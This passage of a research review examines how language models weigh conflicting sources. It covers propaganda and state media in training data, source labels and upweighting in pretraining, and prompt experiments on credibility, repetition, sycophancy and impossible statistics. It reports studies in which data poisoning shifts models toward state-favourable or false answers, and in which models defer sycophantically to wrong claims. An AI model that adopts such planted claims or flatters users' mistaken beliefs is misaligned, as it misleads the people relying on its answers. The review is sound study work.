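The same problem weakens the reply from Alyukov and colleagues. A citation shows what a search found, while a claim learned in training would normally appear without one. Chatbots cited Pravda only for narrow questions, which supports the data-void explanation of the citations but is little evidence about what the models learned in training. The 5% rate is more informative because it includes false answers from any cause. It suggests that any Pravda content in the training data had little effect on the answers to these questions.

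Blocking the propaganda sites could in principle show whether false claims come from search results or from the model's weights. GDI blocked a list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched pairs of answers from Claude. Blocking reduced the number of answers with listed sites in their search results from 30 to one. It made no clear difference to how often the answers agreed with the false claim, with totals of 10 and 13 in the two conditions. The claims might have been in the weights, but other websites might also have repeated them, and the sample is too small to support either explanation.

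Data voids would be a poor test of how models weigh sources even without search. If every available document makes the same false claim, frequency matching predicts that the model will assert it, and so does source weighting, because there is no better source to favour. A useful test needs a few reliable documents that contradict many unreliable ones. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* comes closer. It tested four models on 63 fabrications from influence operations and found that they rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. Even one published fact-check could move a model from hedging to outright rejection, and exploratory analyses suggest that the effect comes through training data.

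If so, a single careful article might outweigh many copies of a fabrication, which frequency matching would not predict. But fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which newspapers also cover, so a larger number of accurate documents probably contradicted the debunked fabrications even without the fact-checks. A fact-check also explicitly labels the claim false, so it may help because of its content, regardless of who publishes it.

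### State media in training data

Research on state-controlled news provides better evidence that propaganda affects training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

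They then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics and leaders were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. That number of documents is within the range at which Slocum and colleagues' models began to accept false claims, although a favourable tone is a looser measure than a specific false answer. The experiment changed only the training data, so it can isolate the data's effect, unlike an audit of search-enabled chatbots.

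The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their training data are secret. In a blind comparison, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of pairs. Across 37 countries, answers in the main local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same patterns. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older ones had. State media could have even more influence in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that they make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

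These results fit several explanations for what a model asserts. State media are common in the data, so a model that matched the frequency of claims there would often repeat their views. State media also read like newspapers, the style that Li and colleagues' models favoured. The difference between languages may arise without any judgement about sources, because a question in Chinese resembles text from the Chinese web, where state media are common.

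## Source labels and upweighting in pretraining

Developers who want good sources to have more influence on a model can label each pretraining document with its source, or upweight chosen sources by showing the model their documents more often. Labelling still leaves ten forum posts and three encyclopedia entries about the bridge in the training data, so any shift towards 1934 has to come from how the model uses the labels. Upweighting changes how often the model sees each claim, so even a model that only matches frequencies will shift.

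### A label against junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits of information the weights must hold. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in new wording, and about one bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

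They then diluted the data. One eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they would test, which they called useful, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, which they called junk. The table compares each model's capacity for the useful facts with that of a model trained for 100 exposures without junk.

| Other seven eighths of the data | Exposures of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
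|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| Junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Junk, with a special token on every useful document | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Junk, with a special token on every useful document | 300 | The same |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | The same |

The model received no explanation of what the special token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own and learn more from them.

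But the junk was no less accurate than the useful data. The same program generated both, and the junk described different people, so it never contradicted a useful fact. The junk was just repeated far less. The useful facts each appeared 100 times, while in two of the runs each person in the junk appeared on average 0.2 times or less during all of training. Memorising a junk biography therefore almost never helped to predict a later one. So the token marked documents whose content would recur, and this would also describe a site that repeated the same false claims across thousands of pages. In the bridge example, a label might help a model retain encyclopedia claims about obscure bridges despite a mass of unrelated forum text. The experiment gives no reason to expect a label to help against forum posts that give another date.

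### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web pages. They put each page's domain name above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, the "cooldown". The loss covered only the page text, not the label. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

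The cooldown is important for questions that name no source. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average fell to 50.3%. What a model learns from labelled text evidently doesn't carry over by itself to unlabelled prompts.

In another run, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average was again 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "Technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. The researchers tentatively offer two explanations. The model may identify which sources are useful and learn more from them, which would be source weighting. Or the labels may only help it organise the data into groups, without indicating which groups are better.

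The random-string results are consistent with both explanations. A model trained from scratch starts with no information about what "wikipedia.org" refers to, so it has to learn a source's value from that source's documents, whatever string is used as the label. The finetuned models of Krasheninnikov and colleagues learned the value of sources labeled with random tags. The topic descriptions are better evidence against source weighting, because they worked almost as well without identifying a publisher.

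In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) ran similar tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. This held only when the prompt included five solved examples, where the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. When the prompt contained just the question, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. The bridge question comes without examples, so the labels might hardly affect it. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the cooldown method and found no gain, possibly because their data and tests were different.

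They found no speed-up from labels that gave a quality score, which is a problem for the source-weighting explanation. If a model uses labels to learn more from better documents, labels that state quality directly should work best. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), qualified this result. It pointed out that the earlier scores had only three levels, because the dataset excludes pages that score below 3 out of 5 and rounds the rest. With scores to one decimal place, the model again matched the ordinary one after 60 billion tokens. Detailed topic labels also helped, but less.

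The need for fine detail fits the grouping explanation somewhat better, since three levels would be enough to show a model which pages to weight more heavily. But all the pages had already passed a quality filter, so there may have been little poor text left to discount.

The follow-up also tested the parts of a web address separately.

| Label above each document | What it reveals | Average score |
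|---|---|---|
| Full address | Site and page | 47.7% |
| Domain | The site | 47.2% |
| Path after the domain | The page, often with words from its title | 46.9% |
| Opening "https" | Nothing | 46.6% |
| None | | 46.7% |

The domain is the only part of the URL that identifies the source, and it produced about half of the gain on its own. The path often summarizes the page, which makes the text easier to predict for reasons unrelated to who published it. The total gain was one percentage point, so the split between domain and path is only approximate. Placing the URL after the text instead of before it gave just 46.8%, consistent with the weak effect of tags at the end of a definition.

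Models can also learn to distinguish something like document quality without labels. When Fan and colleagues put the same five blank tokens above every document, the average rose to 47.1%. The trained model used these tokens differently for documents of high, medium and low quality, so it had apparently learned to sort texts by content or style. It is unknown whether it also learned more from the better documents.

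### Which date would a labelled model give?

Almost none of the benchmarks in these studies compare a common false claim with a rarer true one. The closest is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions and one of the ten benchmarks Gao and colleagues used.

| Training data and model size | TruthfulQA without labels | With labels and a cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| C4, 1.6 billion | 32.0% | 39.5% |
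| RefinedWeb, 1.6 billion | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| DCLM, 600 million | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| DCLM, 1.6 billion | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| DCLM, 3 billion | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| DCLM, 8 billion | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Labels helped at 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections of web text, and at no other size. Each figure comes from a single training run. A higher score may not mean that a model knows more. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training on DCLM but 35.2% at the end, and the model that kept its labels throughout scored 41.0% despite having the worst average of all.

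A label in the prompt has a clearer effect. On common-sense questions, Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Invented addresses that suited each benchmark also raised the model's average score slightly, from 56.7% to 57.2%. An invented site has no record of being right, so the model must have been responding to the words in the address. Like the prompt that looks like an encyclopedia entry, the label changes which kind of text the model continues.

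*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) came closest to testing how labels affect a choice between rival answers. The researchers trained models from scratch on news articles, each headed by its web address, country and continent, and compared them with models trained on the same articles without labels. The test questions, such as when the school year starts, have different answers in different countries. Each prompt named a country, and the researchers checked whether changing it moved the model towards the right answer for each country. At one billion parameters, the models trained with labels passed this test on 7.8% of 1,700 pairs, compared with 6.0% for those trained without. At three billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%.

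So labels helped the model a little in distinguishing rival answers. But both answers were correct in their own country, and the test can't detect a difference when the prompt omits the country. A model trained this way might be better at giving 1931 when asked to write as the forum and 1934 when asked to write as the encyclopedia, but still give either date when the question names neither source.

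A direct test looks feasible, because Gao and colleagues have released their models and data. Someone could search the training pages for facts on which Wikipedia disagrees with a larger number of other sites, then ask the labelled and unlabelled models about them, but nobody seems to have done so. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark for language models, suggests that labelled pretraining might teach models to judge sources, but describes the models trained this way so far as small proofs of concept. Developers have since used labels in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that each of that open model's training documents was preceded by its content type, language, domain and source, because labels make the following text easier to predict. The paper's account of the method includes no test of disputed facts.

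### Repeating the encyclopedia

Developers can't read trillions of tokens to decide which documents to upweight, so they usually train a quality classifier on examples of good and ordinary text. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were conversations with chat assistants and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary examples were random web pages. The developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then decided for each topic how often the model would see pages at each level. In their example, they discard the lowest-quality 40% of pages and show the top 5% seven times, the maximum they allow.

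Suppose a developer keeps all ten forum posts about the bridge and shows each of the three encyclopedia entries k times. A model that matches frequencies then gives 1934 a probability of

3k / (3k + 10)

| Times the model sees each entry | Documents for 1934 and 1931 | Probability of 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | 23% |
| 2 | 6 and 10 | 38% |
| 4 | 12 and 10 | 55% |
| 7 | 21 and 10 | 68% |

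With four passes, a user who always receives the most likely answer gets the correct year. The developer judges which source is reliable, and upweighting turns that judgement into claim frequency, which is all the model learns from. Upweighting applies to whole documents, so if an encyclopedia entry gives the right opening date but the wrong architect, the mistake about the architect also becomes four times as frequent.

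To test whether the source matters beyond the count, researchers could train a second model on nine extra forum posts that give 1934, instead of repeating the encyclopedia entries. Both training sets would contain 1934 twelve times and 1931 ten times. If the model trained on the repeated entries gave 1934 a higher probability than the second model did, frequency alone could not explain the difference. This comparison doesn't appear in the published accounts of upweighting.

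Some developers repeat documents much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection's open model, which was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The developers kept the top 45% of the English web pages that remained after earlier filtering, and showed the model the best of them about twice and the average one about 1.5 times. This used computing power roughly 10% more efficiently than showing all the kept pages equally often. Two passes are too few in the bridge example, because six documents with the correct year are still outnumbered by ten forum posts with the wrong one. The correct year would appear more often only if the classifier also discarded at least five of those posts.

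Developers don't necessarily repeat encyclopedias either. *Olmo 3* lists 3.69 billion available tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, but the main stage of pretraining used only 2.51 billion of them. A polished web page could therefore appear seven times while many Wikipedia articles did not appear at all. In a later stage of 100 billion tokens, 3% came from synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and 5.9% from flashcards based on Reddit posts. A plain question about the bridge looks more like a flashcard than an encyclopedia entry, so a flashcard made from one of the forum posts could disproportionately affect the answer.

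### What happens to copies

Developers also change claim frequency when they remove duplicates. For *Olmo 3*, they discarded exact copies, which made up 67% of the web pages left after basic filtering, and then near-copies, which made up 23% of the remainder. If all ten forum posts were the same pasted leaflet, deduplication would reduce them to one, much as the ideal judge counted them as one witness. If the posters had read the leaflet and written the date in their own words, all ten posts would survive, because the procedure doesn't detect claims that are copied in different words.

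Other developers treat copying as a sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) describes training data in which the number of copies of a web page determines how often the model sees it. A page with two to five copies gets a weight of 3, and the weight rises in steps to 10 for a page with more than 1,000. The developers acknowledge that copying is only an indirect sign of quality. The next table applies these methods to a case in which the ten posts are identical and nobody has copied the encyclopedia entries.

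| Treatment of copies | Documents for 1934 and 1931 | Probability of 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 3 and 10 | 23% |
| Remove them | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| Remove them, then weight by number of copies | 3 and 5 | 38% |

People also copy popular encyclopedia entries, so the weights might favour the encyclopedias. Either way, the developers' measure of quality is a kind of frequency, and a mistake that spreads widely on the web gets a high score.

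### Why twelve readings are not twelve documents

*Olmo 3* cites earlier research showing that the benefit of repeating a document falls rapidly after a handful of passes, and its developers chose their limit of seven after their own tests. The lead of twelve to ten could therefore disappear. If each repeat of an entry has less than about 78% of the effect of the first pass, the three entries together have less effect than the ten posts, and 1931 is again the more likely answer.

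Repeated passes also add no new wording, and GPT-3 learned little from identical copies of a text. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly report that when biographies always used the same sentences, models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about the people in it. So upweighting could leave a model better at reciting the encyclopedias than at answering a question with the date they give.

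The best amount of repetition may also depend on the scale of training. In experiments for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developers kept only data from the best few of 20 quality levels and repeated it to fill a fixed number of tokens. The smallest models did best with the top three levels and the largest with the top six. The developers kept nine levels for the final model, which was larger still. Bigger models trained for longer seem to need broader data, which limits how far a developer can concentrate on a few trusted sources.

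### Whether quality means accuracy

Results from Gao and colleagues allow a rough check of how a quality filter affects factual accuracy. The researchers trained one ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of RefinedWeb and another on the same amount of DCLM, which consists of the RefinedWeb pages that a quality classifier selected.

| Benchmark | RefinedWeb | DCLM (filtered) |
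|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 36.7% | 35.2% |

The filter clearly improved knowledge of school science and academic subjects, but not performance on questions with a popular wrong answer. It may have raised the first two scores by selecting more pages about science, without helping the model on disputed facts. The junk experiments also suggest that removing unrelated text can help a model store the facts that remain. These results show no sign of improvement on disputed facts, but TruthfulQA is too unreliable at this scale to rule out a small one.

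The way developers choose filters doesn't prioritize accuracy either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* evaluated classifiers mainly by how well models trained on the pages they selected could predict other web text that the developers had set aside. This test favors pages that resemble the set-aside text and agree with it. If most of the set-aside pages about the bridge gave 1931, keeping pages with that date would help a filter do well on the test, even if the date was wrong.

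Critics object that quality filters mainly reward style, and pages rewritten to read like Wikipedia do score higher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds evidence about cruder filters, which remove pages using simple rules about features such as word length, symbols and repeated phrases. A standard set of these rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the mathematics, science and programming pages that the developers had chosen to keep. The rules evidently penalise pages that don't look like ordinary prose.

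The developers also tested their own classifier and two widely used ones on a small set of pages chosen to be difficult, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. Their classifier scored 0.91 and the other two scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 1 means always ranking good pages above bad ones and 0.5 is what guessing would get. These scores measure agreement with the developers' idea of a good page, and none of the tests checked whether the claims on a page were true.

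Their classifier was trained on ratings from a large language model, which might in principle rate a page lower for a false claim. To lower the rating of a page that gives the wrong opening date for the bridge, that model would need to have learned the correct date already, and it probably learned the date from much the same web pages.

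## How trained models weigh sources named in the prompt

Conflicting claims are far easier to put in a prompt than in training data, so prompt experiments are much more common. Someone could paste all thirteen documents about the bridge into a chat, each under its publisher's name, and ask for the opening year. If the model answered 1934 only when the names were included, the names must have influenced its answer.

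That would still be only indirect evidence about training. Pretraining data presumably include plenty of text about sources, such as style guides that recommend official records and articles that complain about rumours on social media. From these, a model can learn that a careful writer would trust an agency over an anonymous user, and apply this when a prompt names both. It could do this without having learned more from the agency's own documents during training. Schuster and colleagues also hold that models pick up people's preferences among sources from training data, but their experiments don't test where the preferences come from.

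### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used descriptions of fictional people, companies and buildings, so the models had no stored knowledge of them. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The sources were also fictional: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles like "@GrantedMortal7505".

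Each prompt showed two versions as plain tables, to rule out effects of writing style, and asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. The source preference is the change in an answer's probability when the source names are added:

P(answer | tables with sources) − P(answer | tables without sources)

The researchers averaged each model's preferences over all pairs and both orders of the tables. All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both types of institution over both types of individual. Overall, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

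When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models usually preferred the same source as when answering questions, and preferred it more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, though, they preferred the other source. A model's stated ranking therefore does not reliably predict which source it will follow.

These preferences reflect presumed credibility rather than reliability, because none of the invented sources had a record of being right or wrong.

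### Repetition against credibility

The researchers then tested a claim from one government agency against a social media claim that had extra support. The table shows how much each kind of support changed the models' average preference.

| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
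| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all the models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they stayed with the agency, even though two users supported the claim, as in the first case. Repeating the table had a much larger effect than including a second user, which added only about 4 points when the table appeared twice and about 6 when it appeared once.

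When a user posts the same table twice, the second copy adds almost no evidence, so it should barely change a model's answer. Schuster and colleagues compare the effect of repetition to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. A simpler explanation is that models often copy from the prompt, and a value that appears twice is easier to copy. Either way, ten forum posts in a prompt would probably outweigh three encyclopedia entries, though the experiment used identical tables and real posts would differ in wording.

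Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. They trained it only on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on agencies and social media users with an added instruction to consider credibility.

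| Test | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the agency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 45.9 and 9.6 points | 29.6 and 21.5 points |
| Agency against social media user | 33.2 and 7.2 points | 3.4 and 9.1 points |

Frequency and credibility therefore have separable effects on how a model reads a prompt, and training can reduce one while keeping most of the other. In the second row, repetition originally had about ten times as much influence as source type. The remedy applies to conflicts in the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether it changes answers that come from the weights.

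### Real news sites

A model that ranks types of source may still be poor at ranking sources of the same type. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores that combine several existing ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that one of the sites gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

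Over nearly 670,000 trials, the site's reliability made almost no difference to how far the models moved their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much influence, but that was also small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved on their own answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

This doesn't contradict the ranking of agencies, newspapers and individuals, because a model that ranked sources only by type would treat all 132 news sites alike. Both studies found that popularity matters. Popular sites probably also appear more often in training data, so even a preference between named sources may partly depend on frequency.

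Models may have learned more about these sites than they use. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that the benchmark distinguishes poor estimates of reliability from a failure to use good ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as to rate the source before answering, improved some aspects of the models' judgement. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models processing both images and text have learned credibility estimates for news outlets. These estimates correlate with a professional rating, but the study covers only eight outlets, and the models misjudged some of them.

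### Stating how often a source is right

A prompt can also state how accurate a source has been. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave models difficult multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. For questions a model had answered correctly, they then added a sentence saying that a source with a given accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to that option.

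| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4's nearly flat response kept it from following wrong answers, but it isn't what the stated accuracy would justify. Suppose a model is right with probability a and the source with probability r, and that their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the source's answer are

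(1 − a) r / [a (1 − r)]

Without the added sentence, the four models answered between 43% and 59% of the questions correctly. If a is 50%, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a source that is right 90% of the time, and 4 to 1 against one that is right 20% of the time. By this standard, Gemma used the stated accuracy best, even though it had the most wrong answers in the 90% column. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a model's confidence varies between answers and there may be reason to doubt the stated figure. Ravikiran and Vohra do not claim to know how much deference is right. They also did not measure how often an irrelevant sentence would cause the same switch, so the smallest percentages could be noise.

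Models switched in 41.1% of cases when the prompt said a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, but in only 12.5% when it said most people had. This fits the small effect of naming two users above one table. Models seem to respond much less to a description of a majority than to repeated text. They may be partly right to switch so rarely, since most people would be a poor guide to difficult academic questions.

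Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two much smaller models with Bayes' rule. On a question with four options, a suggestion from a source with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply those odds by about 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right. They also followed a suggestion from the user's dog about as readily as one from a friend.

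Guo and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining could lead models to follow uninformative sources. They built a small artificial model and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It then followed the uninformative source too, though less strongly. If chat training has a similar effect, some of what prompt tests measure comes from those rewards and not from what the model learned about sources in pretraining.

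### Agreeing with the user

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy, which they define as adopting a user's mistaken belief, is one case of a general tendency to revise answers in response to claims in the prompt. They found that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often still as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that switched adopted the source's answer more often than the user's.

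The models followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see their answers, so pleasing the user doesn't seem to explain the errors.

The difference between the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-5.4 may not reflect progress. Shapira and colleagues suggested the most plausible wrong answer to each question and varied the wording, while Ravikiran and Vohra chose wrong answers at random and used one wording.

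A model that rarely follows the user may just be slow to change its answers. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was misled less often, but it also did not adopt most of the correct suggestions.

### Impossible statistics from a confident source

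A source can also seem credible because of how it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst gave a figure alone, with a plausible method, or with that method and supporting statistics. In some chats the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to show an estimate's uncertainty) only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customer accounts. An interval that narrow would require a sample in the millions.

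The researchers scored each answer from 0, if it matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the analyst. A model that gave all four sources equal weight would score 0.25. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else but described a sound method with valid statistics, four of the six models scored between 0.58 and 0.72. In those models, the analyst's claim outweighed the other three, perhaps because the others came with little evidence and did not repeat the same text. Adding the method and statistics changed the average score by 0.45, while disclosing a conflict of interest or giving the senior figure a grander role changed it by less than 0.02.

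Adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased its influence, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. Yet when the models reviewed the customer claim on its own, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chats, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway.

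The overall figure does not show the difference between topics. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. In the disease example, the impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97, which is higher than the accuracy of the underlying measurements allows.

| Model and topic | Spots the flaw in isolation | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
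|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, customers | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, customers | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, disease | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, disease | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

For customers, these three models gave the analyst no more weight with the impossible interval than with no statistics, so they did discount the interval. The best evidence that models fail to act on flaws they can detect comes from the two Claude models on disease. Both nearly always spotted the impossible correlation in isolation, but it made the analyst more influential than a valid correlation did.

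Pradhan and Goley also report that prompts asking the models to check statistics produced only blanket scepticism. That seems too strong for Opus 4.5. When the prompt asked it to look for inconsistencies, its score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics but by only 0.05 for valid ones.

The researchers suggest that the training data is the cause. In published text, technical vocabulary usually goes with good sources, and statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model has little chance to learn that inconsistent ones are a warning. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles the one Li and colleagues gave for the preference for formal prose. In OLMo 3, the blind spot was already present after the first stage of chat training, so later reward training did not create it. The researchers did not test the base model, so the role of pretraining is unknown.

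### How training balances memory and prompt

To compare sources in a prompt, a model must first be able to use information from the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied how this ability develops. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, changing the data in three steps.

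Models trained on documents that stated each detail only once learned to recall facts but could not use new ones from a prompt. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, models learned to do both, but they consistently followed the prompt when it contradicted what they had memorised.

Changing just 1% of the details in the first of the two paragraphs meant that copying from it could predict the second only about 99% of the time. Once a model's memory was more accurate than that, relying on memory gave better predictions. The models then began to lose the ability to use the prompt, and by the end of training they could answer only 31.5% of questions about unfamiliar people whose details were in the prompt. The figure was 84.0% when some people appeared far more often than others in the training data, because the models still needed the surrounding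 text to predict details about the rare ones.

With this last kind of data, models came to rely on memory for the most frequent 5% of people and on the prompt for the rarest 5%. Claim frequency can therefore affect both which answer a model learns and how firmly it keeps to that answer. If a wrong opening date for a bridge appeared in thousands of training documents, a correct document in the prompt might not change the model's answer. Kim and colleagues did not test this, since their wrong details were random and never outnumbered the right ones.

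In the 1% experiment, the models also learned from next-token training how much to rely on a source, in this case the earlier part of the same document. Reliability again meant agreement with other text. The models learned to give less weight to earlier text in general, and had no names or styles to help them tell reliable documents from unreliable ones.

Open models pretrained on ordinary text also came to rely less on the prompt and more on memory as training went on, but instruction tuning, a common part of chat training, reversed this. When the prompt conflicted with memory, Pythia 6.9B answered from memory 87% of the time before instruction tuning and 18% afterwards. For OLMo 7B, the figure fell from 55% to 21%. The chat models in the other prompt studies may therefore treat sources in a prompt quite differently from their base models.

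### Ranking sources without having learned from the ranking

A model could choose 1934 when a prompt names the forum and the encyclopedias, and still answer 1931 when the question names neither. A prompt that names both sources presents them and their dates together, so the model can compare them before answering. In pretraining, the same documents may be billions of tokens apart, and each one changes the weights without any such comparison. The model's ranking of the sources can affect its answer when neither is named only if the ranking changes how much the model learns from each document or which stored date it retrieves. It can change learning only from documents the model trains on after the ranking has developed.

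Pruning experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model can lose much of its response to sources in the prompt while keeping the facts it has stored. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen because they supported sycophancy. The models became less responsive to credible sources, including sources that corrected their mistakes, but their factual recall hardly changed. Some of this separation was built in, because the selection method deliberately spared weights that mattered for ordinary factual answers.

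Slocum and colleagues found a similar gap in finetuning, where attributing a false claim to a well-known institution did not make it more persuasive. But the gap isn't inevitable, since models in the tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues learned more from sources with a good record.

A direct comparison would use the same documents in the prompt and in finetuning, such as the fictional facts and sources from Schuster and colleagues. Researchers could put one agency's claim in a prompt and add differently worded social media posts contradicting it until the model's answer changed. They could then finetune copies of the model on the same documents, varying the number of posts, and ask the question without naming a source. If it took about as many posts to change the answer in both tests, the model would be giving the agency similar weight in the prompt and in finetuning. If one or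 two posts were enough after finetuning but the prompt required many more, the model's ranking of sources would have little influence on what it learns.
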